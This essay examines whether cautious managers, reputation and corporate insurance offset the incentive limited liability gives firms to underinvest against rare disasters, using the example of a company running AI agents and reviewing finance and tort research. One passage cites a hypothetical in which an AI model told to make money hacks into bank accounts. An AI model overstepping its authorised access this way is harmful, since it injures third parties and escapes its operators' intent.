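# Do reputation and cautious managers offset the incentive limited liability gives firms to accept rare disasters?

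## What does limited liability predict, and why might firms be more careful than that?

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its remaining debts. As Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) put it in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, a person who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. The rule protects everything else the shareholders own, including their houses, savings and shares in other companies. A court can still order the company itself to pay for all the harm it has caused, and the company must pay until its assets run out. The rule had prevailed in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century when Hansmann and Kraakman examined it in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991).

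The rule treats a debt to a bank and a debt to an injured stranger alike. But a bank that doubts a company can repay will charge more interest or refuse to lend, while someone who lives downstream from a chemical plant makes no bargain with its owners and receives nothing in advance for the risk. If the plant injures that person, they have a tort claim, which is a claim for a wrongful injury that does not rest on a contract. Economists have long argued that limited liability gives companies a reason to spend too little on preventing very large accidents, because part of the loss will fall on people who never agreed to bear it. The usual reply is that real companies are more cautious than this theory implies. The disagreement began with oil spills, asbestos and nuclear plants, and it now extends to companies that run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other computer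 systems with little supervision.

### The judgment-proof problem

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either would take everything they have.

In the model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a fixed harm, H. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)H. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral injurer that is liable for any accident it causes, but whose assets y are smaller than H, can pay at most y in damages, so it minimises x + p(x)y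 instead. Each reduction in probability is worth less to this injurer than to society, so it takes less care. If its assets are low enough, it takes none.

The weak incentive also affects which activities a company takes up. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because its own penalty stops at $100 million. Running the plant carefully would not settle whether the utility should have built it.

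How much care a company takes depends a good deal on the legal standard. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. This gives it a stronger incentive to be careful, because meeting the standard removes its liability entirely. In the model, injurers therefore take the right amount of care even when their assets are somewhat less than the harm. How much this helps depends on the size of the shortfall.

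### A $2 billion company and a $100 billion harm

For a company, what the owners stand to lose is firm value, V: the market value of their stake, including expected future profits and the worth of the brand. Under strict liability, a safeguard that makes an accident less likely then has two different values:

- to society, (fall in probability) × H
- to the owners, at most (fall in probability) × min(H, V)

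Here min(H, V) means the smaller of H and V. While the harm, H, is less than the company's value, V, the owners' figure can match society's and liability can work as intended. Once H exceeds V, the owners' figure stops growing while society's continues to rise.

Owners may lose less than V even in a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a company with net assets of $3 billion that causes $10 billion of damage. Its victims might well settle for $2.5 billion, since they could never collect more than $3 billion and a trial would be slow and might fail. Owners can also wind up a company before the harm comes to light. In American states, shareholders are commonly liable for a dissolved company's debts for only three to five years.

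Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs AI agents that could, in a very bad case, cause $100 billion of harm to third parties, meaning people who are not its customers, investors, suppliers or employees. These figures are hypothetical, but harm on that scale has happened before. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and argues that an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could do worse. Now suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly probability of the disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. That reduction of 9 in 100,000, multiplied by the $100 billion of harm, is worth $9 million a year to society, but it is worth only $180,000 a year to the owners, who can lose at most the company's $2 billion.

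Any safeguard that costs between $180,000 and $9 million a year is therefore worth buying for society but not for the owners. One that costs $1 million a year would leave society $8 million better off and the owners $820,000 worse off. The upper limit is fifty times the lower one because H is fifty times V, and this ratio would be the same at any probability of disaster.

The negligence rule barely narrows the shortfall in care. If a court would accept the safeguard as due care, a company that installs it owes nothing even in the 1 in 100,000 case that remains, so the owners save their entire expected loss of $200,000 (1 in 10,000 times $2 billion). They would still refuse to pay $1 million for it. The company's size matters much more. A company worth $300 billion could lose the full $100 billion, so the formula predicts no shortfall in its care for a harm of that size.

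The smaller company can take on this risk through two routine choices, without anyone deciding to gamble. It chooses how much freedom to give its agents, including which systems they can change, how much money they can move, and whether they need approval before an irreversible step. It also chooses how much to spend on human reviewers, monitoring software and tests before release. Agents with more freedom and less checking can finish more work at lower cost. The owners keep that saving every day, while most of the cost of a rare disaster would fall on strangers.

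In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe how harm might begin when a user tells an AI model to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer (the company that built the model) intended. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law for failing to take reasonable precautions. In the example above, the operator, the company that puts an agent to work, makes the choices, and it may or may not be the developer. Whoever is liable, they argue, tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms whose damages would exceed its capitalization.

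### Making shareholders pay the rest

One remedy is to make shareholders pay what the company cannot. Easterbrook and Fischel explain what would be lost. Limited liability lets shareholders watch managers less closely and one another not at all. Without it, each shareholder would want the others to be rich, and would worry when a wealthy one sold to a poor one. Limited liability also makes each share in a company worth the same to every buyer, so shares trade at a single price. That price conveys information about the company and lets an outsider buy control and replace bad managers. Investors can spread their money over many companies without one failure ruining them, and managers can then back risky projects that are worthwhile on average. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that companies shift costs onto injured strangers and call this a real drawback of limited liability. They consider it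 exaggerated, mainly because companies have their own reasons to buy insurance, and insurers charge for risk, as lenders do.

Hansmann and Kraakman answered that most of these advantages would survive a narrower reform. Shareholders would be liable only for torts, each in proportion to the shares they held. If a hotel fire left $200 million of damages unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million. Under the rule for ordinary partnerships, that investor could owe all $200 million. Nobody would need to know how rich the other shareholders were, and banks and other lenders would bear their losses as they do now. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that the merits depend on facts that are hard to establish, and that the burden of proof should now rest on those who defend limited liability.

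Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. Under their proposal, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in such a company would then owe $25,000, which would be painful but possible to pay. In the running example, the unpaid harm is $98 billion, or 49 times the company's value, so the same investor would owe $245,000, more than twice the whole portfolio. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that unlimited liability only moves the limit back to the point of personal bankruptcy. Their reform would greatly reduce the unpaid harm, but it might not eliminate it in a disaster this large.

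Tort claims have bankrupted relatively few public companies, which could mean that the problem is rare. But settlements like the $2.5 billion one above may partly explain this, because they keep a company alive and leave its victims underpaid. Asbestos is the main exception. By 1991 asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven companies, and the trust that took over the claims against one of them, Johns-Manville, had spent its $1.7 billion after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. This is good evidence that a large company can do more harm than it can pay for, but much weaker evidence about how limited liability affects care, because it doesn't show whether the company would have behaved differently with more to lose.

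### The sceptical case

The formula (fall in probability) × min(H, V) assumes that owners are indifferent to risk, that managers want what the owners want, and that an accident costs the company nothing beyond damages. A sceptic can dispute all three assumptions, because executives, customers and regulators each add a private cost that the formula leaves out. A diversified shareholder, who holds many companies, loses little when one fails, but the executives who run it have much of their wealth, income and career tied to it. Easterbrook and Fischel use this point to explain why companies insure. An accident can also drive away customers it didn't harm, so that a company that owes $20 million in damages loses several times as much in sales. And a regulator can investigate the company, suspend its business or write new rules for its whole industry even when the damages are far below V.

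These costs might even make companies too careful. But Hansmann and Kraakman find it implausible that managers in hazardous industries generally overreact to the threat of bankruptcy already, partly because many of the worst harms would emerge only ten or twenty years later, after the managers had left.

The sceptic has a better argument: a company can guard against the $100 billion disaster without thinking about it. A rule that agents must get approval before any irreversible step also prevents ordinary blunders, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account. If the rule saves the company $820,000 a year in such blunders, it is worth paying $1 million for, and the public gets protection against the disaster for free. This argument works only to the extent that the two kinds of accident have the same causes, and it gives the company no extra reason to buy a safeguard that prevents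 only the disaster.

To close the gap completely, the private costs would have to add $8.82 million a year to the owners' $180,000. A cost that arises only if the disaster happens is also weighted by the disaster's 9-in-100,000 chance, so it would have to matter to the people in charge as much as a further loss of $98 billion. Costs that arise beforehand, such as when a customer refuses to sign without an audit, are not reduced in this way.

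"Companies are more careful than that" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that these checks exist, which neither side of the legal debate denies. A stronger claim is that they offset the incentive to risk ordinary accidents, where the harm is less than the company is worth. Liability already provides much of the incentive to prevent these accidents, so the checks need only make up for its gaps, such as victims who never sue. The strongest claim is that the checks offset the incentive to risk catastrophes, where they would have to supply 98% of the incentive for care in the running example. Evidence for either of the weaker claims does not establish this one.

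Theory also gives reasons to expect a difference. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that when potential losses are extremely large, a company may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for bearing the risk of bankruptcy than to insure, and may also reduce its capital. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws mostly on theoretical work and concludes that market forces reinforce liability for small risks and for accidents with a company's products, but discipline companies too little when a catastrophe harms people by other means. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in concluding that other checks are inadequate, but Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, take a similar view on this point.

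## Are executives more cautious than their shareholders?

An executive whose wealth and career depend on one company has reasons to turn down a gamble that a diversified shareholder would welcome. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, trace this argument to several older works, including Amihud and Lev (1981) on mergers and Smith and Stulz (1985) on how companies hedge.

Amihud and Lev found some evidence that executives are more cautious than their shareholders. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2010) report in *Large Shareholder Diversification And Corporate Risk-Taking* that Amihud and Lev found companies bought fewer businesses in unrelated industries when one shareholder held a large block of shares. This is consistent with managers buying unrelated businesses to reduce their own risk unless an owner is strong enough to stop them.

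Finance scholars usually treat managers' caution as a fault because it lowers shareholders' profits. But it might benefit a stranger whose bank account an AI agent could reach. The stranger benefits only if cautious managers prevent accidents, and managers have other ways to protect themselves.

### What the safeguard is worth to one executive

Suppose the woman who runs the $2 billion company in the running example has $50 million. She keeps 80% of it, $40 million, in the company's shares, which gives her 2% of the company. The disaster would leave her with only the other $10 million, which is safe elsewhere.

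How much she would give up to avoid this depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes losing a given share of their wealth. Zero means indifference to risk. In the standard formula, one more dollar is worth 1/w^γ to a person with wealth w, where γ is relative risk aversion. If γ is 3, losing a dollar hurts her 125 times as much when she has $10 million as when she has $50 million, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

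Adding up the value of every dollar between $10 million and $50 million, and dividing by the value of a dollar to her today, gives (in millions):

[1/(2 × 10²) − 1/(2 × 50²)] ÷ (1/50³) = 600

The executive would lose $40 million in a disaster, but she weighs that loss as a risk-neutral person would weigh $600 million. The safeguard lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 9 in 100,000, so it is worth $54,000 a year to her. She bears only 2% of what the company spends, so she would approve up to $2.7 million a year, 15 times the $180,000 that diversified owners would want. She would buy the $1 million safeguard that they would refuse, because her share of the cost is only $20,000. She would still turn down one that cost $5 million, although it would be worth $9 million to society.

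This supports the sceptic's view, but it depends heavily on two numbers that outsiders rarely know. The table shows the most she would approve each year, assuming she has $50 million in every case.

| Relative risk aversion | 80% of her wealth in the company | 20% of her wealth in the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $900,000 | $225,000 |
| 3 | $2.7 million | $250,000 |
| 4 | $9.3 million | $290,000 |

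At the top left she is only twice as careful as the owners. At the bottom left she is slightly more careful than society would want. With 20% of her wealth in the company she is never much more careful than the owners, however much she dislikes risk, because the disaster would still leave her with $40 million. In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, Gormley, Matsa and Milbourne (2013) gave the typical manager in their example a relative risk aversion of 2 and a third of her wealth in the company. With those values, she would approve about $270,000.

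She would pay exactly as much to prevent a $3 billion disaster as the $100 billion one, because either would wipe out her shares.

People with most of their money in one company may also be less averse to risk than most. In an earlier draft under the same title, Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2009) mention that insiders who choose to stay undiversified may enjoy risk. A founder who could have sold shares years ago but kept them all may have a relative risk aversion well below 3.

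### Owners with one company and owners with many

If the theory is right, companies whose owners have everything in one business should take fewer risks than companies whose owners have spread their money. Faccio and colleagues tested this on 46,691 European companies, about 95% of them private. They used ownership records to identify each company's largest shareholder, tracing chains of holding companies where necessary. They then counted the other companies in which that person or group held shares. The largest shareholder controlled 64% of the votes on average, so this shareholder presumably had a say in how much risk the company took.

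Half of these owners held shares in only one company in the records, but one held shares in 972. Faccio and colleagues measured risk by taking each company's yearly profit as a percentage of its assets, subtracting the national average, and calculating how much the result varied over at least five years. This variation was about 7% larger for companies whose owner was at the 75th percentile of diversification than for those whose owner was at the 25th. The estimate fell to a little over 4% when they compared companies under the same shareholder as that shareholder's holdings changed.

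A bold investor might both own many companies and prefer risky ones, in which case diversification would not be the cause of the risk-taking. To test this, Faccio and colleagues looked at inheritances. In 84 companies with enough data, a controlling shareholder gave way to someone with the same surname. The heirs were less diversified on average than the people they replaced, and the typical swing in these companies' profits fell from 4.5% of assets to 3.8%. Some heirs already held shares in other companies, and inheriting made them more diversified. In 29 of those other companies, the typical swing rose from 4.8% to 7.0%.

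Both changes go in the directions the theory predicts, but the samples are small, and differences of that size would arise by chance about one time in twelve. A family business also changes in many other ways when a new generation takes over.

The study supports the claim that people take less risk when more of their wealth depends on one company, but it doesn't show how large the effect on safety would be. Its subjects were controlling owners, who can change a company's course without asking anyone, whereas a hired executive with 2% of the shares has to persuade a board. Swings in profit are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A company that runs AI agents with too few checks could report steady profits for ten years, and the money it saved on reviewers would raise those profits.

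### Managers who became harder to replace

Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it Safe?* offers more direct evidence on hired executives. During the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who takes over a company against its managers' wishes usually replaces them, so these laws gave managers more freedom to run companies as they liked. Each state's law covered companies incorporated there, many of which had their headquarters elsewhere. Gormley and Matsa could therefore compare companies that had gained protection with others in the same industry and local economy that had not.

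The protected companies became safer for the people who ran them. Their share prices became about 5% less volatile, their cash holdings rose by 13%, and they bought 27% more businesses than similar companies without protection. Two-thirds of the extra purchases were in industries new to the buyer, and many of the businesses they bought produced plenty of cash. Investors disliked these deals. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 1.2% relative to the market when it announced one.

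Gormley and Matsa found that the increase in acquisitions came from companies with more debt, less cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, and only from those whose managers owned an above-average share of the company. If managers had been buying businesses because they like to run something large, the purchases should have come mainly from companies with money to spare. The increase was strongest where the chief executive was under 55 and had more of a career left to protect. Managers who bought more businesses were also less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years. Earlier studies of the same laws found no rise in acquisitions, which Gormley and Matsa attribute to mistakes in the statistical method.

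This is good evidence that executives are more cautious than their shareholders, and that a larger personal stake makes them more so. But managers became more cautious when the laws took away some of shareholders' power over them. Before that, the threat of a takeover pushed managers towards the amount of risk shareholders wanted. Anyone who argues that cautious executives offset the incentive from limited liability must therefore also assume that shareholders will let them be cautious.

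### Safer operations or a safer job?

None of the changes that followed the takeover laws made an accident less likely. Holding more cash or owning a second business in another industry helps a company survive a bad year, but neither reduces the chance that a chemical tank leaks. The relevant test is how a company responds when it discovers that it may owe a great deal for harm it has done to people.

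Gormley and Matsa (2011) studied this situation in *Growing Out of Trouble?* The American government publishes a list of substances that cause cancer or probably do. When it adds a chemical, companies whose workers have handled it face a new danger that those workers will fall ill and the company will have to pay. Asbestos, the well-known precedent, had bankrupted at least 85 companies by the mid-2000s. Gormley and Matsa used an official workplace survey that predated all the listings they studied to see which industries used each of 121 newly listed chemicals. They then compared 2,209 companies in those industries with 8,373 in similar industries that didn't use the chemicals.

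Within a few years, the exposed companies' assets were about 10% larger than those of the others, and at least 47% of the growth came from buying other businesses. Exposed industries made 6.6% more acquisitions. The companies paid takeover premiums almost 14 percentage points higher than other buyers did, and chose large, cash-rich targets, often in unrelated industries. Their own shares performed 1.3 percentage points worse when the deals were announced. Assets grew by 38% at companies already close to bankruptcy, but not at all at those with little risk of it.

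The study has only indirect evidence on whether the companies also made their factories safer. Sales rose by a similar amount to assets, which would not have happened if the new assets had been ventilation, protective equipment and the like. Gormley and Matsa therefore conclude that the companies were expanding and not strictly investing to protect workers. Some may have done both, but nobody measured accidents or how much of each chemical workers breathed in. Much of the danger also came from past exposure, which no safeguard could undo, so a manager who wanted protection from those claims could do little except strengthen the company's finances.

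Gormley and Matsa give the tobacco industry as a parallel, though it had more room to choose. After the US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, the big cigarette companies moved into dog food, whisky and oil. After research on second-hand smoke appeared in 1981, R.J. Reynolds bought Nabisco, and Philip Morris bought General Foods and later Kraft. These purchases gave managers a business that could survive without cigarettes but did nothing to help smokers.

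A company's response depended heavily on who controlled it. Companies with weak shareholder rights grew by about 34%, while those with strong shareholder rights did not grow and instead raised dividends and share buybacks by about 46%. Companies where managers owned few shares, or where large institutions owned many, also paid out more. Gormley and Matsa interpret this as showing what shareholders prefer when a company's prospects worsen. The judgment-proof model would also predict it, because money paid out to shareholders is no longer in the company when sick workers claim it.

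Victims may therefore gain from a manager's self-interested purchases of other businesses, because a court can use the assets of those businesses to compensate them. As a lawyer told Gormley and Matsa, if the driver who hit you wins the lottery, "it is the victim's lucky day". Suppose the company in the running example issues new shares to buy another business worth $2 billion. The firm's value doubles to $4 billion, and the amount its owners would spend on the safeguard doubles from $180,000 to $360,000.

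The purchase protects the executive only against losses of moderate size. A $3 billion liability would have ruined the old company and would leave the new one with $1 billion, but the $100 billion disaster would ruin both. She can protect herself against a loss that large only by making the disaster less likely or by holding fewer shares. We can infer little from the chemical companies about which she would choose, because their liabilities were much smaller. According to Gormley and colleagues, the typical liability was around 5% of a company's assets, which was enough to raise the median company's chance of financial distress thirtyfold. The $100 billion loss is fifty times the value of the old company.

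### How stock options change the calculation

Managers may be too cautious for their shareholders, and companies commonly try to correct this by paying them in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. It becomes very valuable if the share price rises far above that price. If the share price falls below it, the option is worth nothing and a further fall costs the executive nothing more, much as limited liability caps a shareholder's losses.

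In theory, options could still make her more careful, because they magnify every movement in the share price and a person who dislikes risk may not want her wealth to swing so much. Gormley and colleagues returned to the newly listed chemicals to see what happened in practice. Limiting the sample to companies with details of chief executives' pay left 143 exposed companies and 341 others. For each chief executive, they estimated how much her holdings would gain if the share price became more volatile, a figure that is higher for someone with many options. They used the figure from the year before the chemical was listed, so that the company could not have set the pay in response to the listing.

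Executives who gained more from volatility did less to reduce risk. They built up less cash, made smaller cuts to research, and were less likely to buy businesses in other industries. An executive whose gain from volatility was one standard deviation above average was 2.5 percentage points less likely to make such a purchase in any given year. After a listing, the variance of an exposed company's share price rose by about 0.10 on average, and by about 50% more than that where the executive's gain from volatility was one standard deviation higher. Among executives with the same gain from volatility, those more exposed to the share price tended to do more to reduce debt and build up cash.

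Companies that hire bold executives might also give them more options. Gormley and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared companies with similar debts, bankruptcy risk and executives of similar age and tenure, but they accept that they cannot rule this explanation out. Even so, the study is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies with and without options, because the listings came as a surprise. It shows that options weaken an executive's wish to protect the company, but because its outcomes are again financial, it doesn't show whether they also weaken her interest in preventing accidents.

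In the running example, options would make the executive less willing to spend on safeguards. Suppose she holds $40 million in options instead of shares, and that a 1% fall in the share price takes 2% off their value. The disaster would still wipe out all $40 million, so preventing it is still worth $54,000 a year to her. But a $1 million safeguard now costs her $40,000 instead of $20,000, because options magnify small losses. The most she would approve falls from $2.7 million to $1.35 million. If the share price has already dropped so far that her options are almost worthless, she has little left to lose and would pay very little to prevent the disaster.

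Boards also responded to the listings by giving chief executives new pay that depended less on the share price and rewarded volatility less, although several years passed before this made much difference to an executive's total holdings. The executives moved faster, cashing in over $1 million more in options than their counterparts elsewhere, with most of the change in the first two years. This weakens the sceptic's case, because an executive who learns of a new danger can reduce her own exposure and leave the company as dangerous as it was. If the woman in the example cut her stake from 80% of her wealth to 20%, the amount she would spend on the safeguard would fall from $2.7 million to $250,000. A large stake also doesn't guarantee prudence when executives keep it, as many heads of banks did until 2008.

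### Severance pay and directors' insurance

Severance pay can make an executive less cautious by reducing her loss in a disaster. Suppose her contract guarantees her $10 million if she has to leave, from money set aside so that she receives it even if the company is bankrupt. The disaster would now leave her with $20 million instead of $10 million. The most she would approve spending on the safeguard falls from $2.7 million to about $590,000, so she would reject the one that costs $1 million. A promise from the company alone would weaken her caution much less, since a bankrupt company may not be able to keep it.

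Lawsuits against executives could have the opposite effect. Suppose that after the disaster a court could also take $5 million of the $10 million she had left. The safeguard would then be worth about $223,000 a year to her, and she would approve spending up to $11 million on it, more than society's $9 million. The formula is probably too sensitive to the loss of someone's last few million dollars. Still, the threat of personal liability could plausibly make an executive more careful than a large shareholding would.

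Companies usually remove most of that threat by buying directors' and officers' insurance, which pays the costs when someone sues a director or senior executive. Egger, Radulescu and Rees (2014), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and the Demand for D&O Insurance by Listed Companies*, report that 95% of the Fortune 500 have it. Shareholders bring about half of the lawsuits, and employees, customers, suppliers and others bring the rest. Some policies repay the company for covering an executive's costs. Others pay the executive directly when the company cannot, which matters most if the disaster has bankrupted it. Directors' and officers' insurance is separate from a company's insurance against its own losses.

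The cover is large compared with what most executives would have left. In a 2008 survey of American companies, it averaged $10.6 million overall and $129 million for companies with more than $10 billion in assets. An insurer worried about careless executives would normally make them pay the first part of any claim. In the survey, this deductible averaged only about 2% of the cover, and many policies that protect individuals had none.

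Insurers gave Egger and colleagues two reasons for being so relaxed: fraud and deception cancel the policy, and before selling one, insurers examine how the company is run and the records of the people to be covered. When they have serious doubts, they prefer not to offer a policy. These checks might catch a dishonest executive, but they would do less to stop the sort of person the insurance exists to protect, such as an honest executive who gives AI agents too much freedom because she thinks the risk is small.

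Research on whether the insurance makes executives careless is mixed. Egger and colleagues describe one study in which companies whose directors had more cover paid higher prices for the businesses they bought, as one would expect if the directors worried less about being sued. Another found that newly public companies with more cover did worse over the next three years. But a study of companies traded in New York found that shareholders gained on average from the insurance. These studies measured investors' gains and losses, and they give little reason to think that the insurance makes executives careless about strangers. They do show that a company can remove one of the strongest personal reasons for care at modest cost.

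### The fear of falling behind

An executive can also lose her job because a competitor overtook her company. In most years a $1 million safeguard would prevent nothing and would make the company a little slower than rivals that let their agents work with fewer checks. Customers might notice the difference within months, and the board soon after.

A small risk of this kind would change her decision. Suppose losing her job would cost her $5 million in future pay, and the safeguard raises the chance of that by one percentage point a year. This added risk costs her at least $50,000 a year on top of her $20,000 share of the price, while her gain from a smaller chance of disaster is still $54,000. She would turn the safeguard down, even with 80% of her fortune in the company and a relative risk aversion of 3.

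If a rule required every competitor to install the same safeguard, she would not fall behind them by installing it. Her cost would drop back to $20,000, and she would have good reason to support the rule, even though she would not have bought the safeguard on her own.

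## What does corporate insurance show about caution?

An executive who fears for her own wealth can have the company buy insurance, and most large companies do. This seems to support the sceptic, because insurance costs more than it pays out on average. Suppose a $100 million warehouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, but an insurer must cover its costs and earn a profit, so it might charge $130,000. A diversified shareholder gains nothing from the extra $30,000, because one burnt warehouse barely affects her.

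For this reason, Main (1982) argued in *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations* that buying insurance should lower the value of a large public company. Yet when he surveyed the 500 largest American industrial companies, 55% of the 189 that responded said they insured more than three-quarters of the risks they considered insurable.

A company may buy insurance for several reasons, most of which are weak evidence of how it treats strangers. One exception is the sceptic's explanation that executives are protecting themselves at their shareholders' expense, since executives who do that would presumably pay for safeguards too.

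### Why companies buy insurance

A cautious manager might buy insurance because she wants it herself. Shareholders might also agree to it because she would otherwise demand higher pay for tying her career to a company that one fire could ruin. Ehling, Kalay and Pant (2013) point out in *Agency and Corporate Purchase of Insurance* that insurance can be better for everyone if it costs less than the extra pay. Insurance is direct evidence of executives' caution only if it is bought for one of these reasons.

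Bankruptcy is expensive even if nobody at the company is cautious. Main describes a company that could profitably rebuild after a huge loss, but whose lenders refuse to lend or charge a very high rate. Insurance money would let it rebuild. Even diversified owners can want this insurance, because without it the company would miss a good investment. Ehling and colleagues summarise a related argument that Mayers and Smith made in 1982, that companies that would lose more in a bankruptcy should buy more insurance. The cost of bankruptcy also gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that could ruin it, but this reason stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company is worth.

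Lenders often require insurance in their loan agreements. Otherwise, a company could borrow money and then cancel all its policies, which would save its shareholders the premiums but leave its lenders with more of the risk. The judgment-proof model describes the same incentive, but strangers living downstream of a company have no loan agreement through which to require insurance.

Companies sometimes buy insurance because the law requires it or because it can reduce their taxes, reasons that have nothing to do with caution. A 1990 American law required companies that drilled for oil offshore to show that they could pay for a spill, but only up to $150 million. Insurance can reduce taxes because, when prices rise, replacing a factory costs more than its value in the company's accounts. According to Main, tax law generally let an uninsured company deduct only the value in its accounts, while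 an insured company could receive the full replacement cost untaxed if it rebuilt.

Finally, insurers know a great deal about accidents. They inspect buildings, assess hazards and handle claims. Some companies told Main that they turned to insurers when entering a new business because insurers understood its risks better. A company that buys insurance for the inspections may become safer even if its executives don't particularly fear losses.

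Main asked chief executives to score eight possible reasons for buying insurance from 1 to 5, and 232 companies replied. Protecting the company's supply of cash scored highest, at 4.1, followed by steadier earnings at 4.0. Taxes scored 2.4 and lenders' requirements 2.3. The high scores fit the bankruptcy explanation, but executives afraid for their own wealth could also have given them by presenting their worries as the company's. Main did not offer that fear as an answer, and few executives would have admitted to it. He also found it hard to see why steady earnings would justify insuring anything except catastrophes, since a large company's small losses average out from year to year.

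### Do cautious managers buy more?

Ehling and colleagues tried to isolate managers' own motives by studying the property insurance of 48 American companies between 1996 and 2002. People who control a company enjoy benefits that its other shareholders don't, and may lose those benefits if the company gets into trouble. To estimate these benefits, the researchers compared each company's share price with the price of a combination of options that pays the same but carries no vote. The shares cost 0.14% more on average. A larger difference presumably meant that control of the company was worth more.

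Companies where control was worth more tended to buy higher limits of cover, as the sceptic would expect. But in the main tests, a link this strong would appear by chance about one time in ten even if none existed. The result became stronger when Ehling and colleagues dropped an adjustment for taxes. Their measure of control's value is also noisy, since it gave votes in some companies a negative value. The size of managers' shareholdings, a more obvious sign of what they had at stake, made no clear difference.

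*Corporate risk management* (Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen, 2005) offers a better test, based on a sudden change in the price of insurance. In 1985 and 1986, American insurers sharply raised the price of product liability insurance, which pays when a defective product hurts someone. Many companies were offered cover at several times the old price, with lower limits. The paper compares 55 companies that kept their cover with 60 that dropped it, looking at both groups as they were before the price rise.

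Large companies and companies with no debt were more likely to drop their cover, probably because they could absorb a loss. But among companies with debt, those with more debt were also more likely to drop it. A one-standard-deviation increase in debt relative to equity lowered the chance of keeping cover by 15 to 21 percentage points. Beatty and colleagues attribute this to limited liability, because owners of a heavily indebted company would bear less of a very large claim. Such companies may also have had less cash to spend on higher premiums. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that limited liability affects how companies handle the risk of hurting people.

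Companies whose managers held more stock options were less likely to keep their insurance, especially if the shares were trading below the price at which the options let managers buy them. Managers' shareholdings again had no clear effect. Both studies were small and could have missed an effect, but the sceptic's argument depends on executives with large stakes insisting on protection, and neither study found that they did.

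Companies that dropped their insurance may have compensated by reducing other risks. Their share prices were about as volatile in 1984 as those of companies that kept their cover, but by 1989 the typical daily swing was 2.7% at companies that had dropped it and 3.7% at those that had kept it. Beatty and colleagues had no data on whether the companies without insurance also made their products safer.

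### The losses companies leave uninsured

If executives bought insurance out of caution, they would insure first against the losses that could ruin the company. Until the early 1990s the oil company BP, like most of its rivals, insured against large losses and paid for small ones itself. Then it began insuring against small losses and paying for large ones itself. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 2020, a reprint of an article from the early 1990s) explains that BP's investors could spread the risk of a large loss across their other holdings, so BP needed insurers mainly for their skill at monitoring smaller risks and processing claims. For very large or specialised risks, insurers had less money and less expertise than BP. They would also have raised BP's premiums after a loss to recover what they had paid, so BP would have borne the cost anyway.

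*Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance* reports that about ten years later BP bought only the insurance that laws or contracts required. BP's insurance manager saw no point in transferring risk to a smaller and weaker company. An oil analyst told Coppack that no event could damage an oil major by itself, though a poor response to one could.

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's main cover came from Jupiter, an insurer it owned. Jupiter's limit was $700 million, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. BP put the damage above $53.8 billion, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. BP was large enough to survive a bill more than 75 times the limit, but a $2 billion company would have left most of that bill unpaid.

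BP did more to protect its directors. The Insurance Insider's *(Re)insurers face $400mn BP D&O claim* reports that the company bought $400 million of directors' and officers' insurance from outside insurers. The policy was designed to pay executives directly when the company could not, but it did nothing to prevent a spill.

Other companies also leave their largest losses uninsured. Doherty and Smith found that in the early 1990s, companies had very little cover for catastrophic losses between $10 million and $500 million and almost none above that. Froot found a similar pattern in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (1999) among insurers, which buy their own cover, called reinsurance, against hurricanes and earthquakes. Reinsurance paid for a large share of moderate losses, but for less than 30 cents of each further dollar once a disaster had cost the industry about $8 billion. Disasters of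 that size had roughly a 9% chance of happening each year. In theory, an insurer with a limited budget should instead cover its largest losses first.

High prices explain some of this. In 1997 USAA, an insurer for American military families, arranged cover for hurricane losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. The investors who provided it received 9.1 times their expected loss. In a 2001 version of the paper, Froot considered eight explanations for thin cover and high prices. He thought the best explanation was that supply is short because reinsurers have difficulty raising capital and can use their market power to keep prices up.

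Executives could therefore be more cautious than their shareholders and still refuse to insure against the worst losses. The executive in the running example, with most of her wealth in the company, would approve paying up to 15 times the expected loss to insure against complete ruin. The typical manager described by Gormley and colleagues would approve paying only up to 1.5 times, far less than what USAA paid.

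### Insuring harm to strangers

Most of this evidence concerns a company's own property, or products whose victims are often its customers, rather than harm to strangers. Owners get the full benefit of insuring against a fire at the company, because it cannot destroy more company property than the company owns. But they get only part of the benefit of insuring against harm to strangers when that harm could exceed everything the company has.

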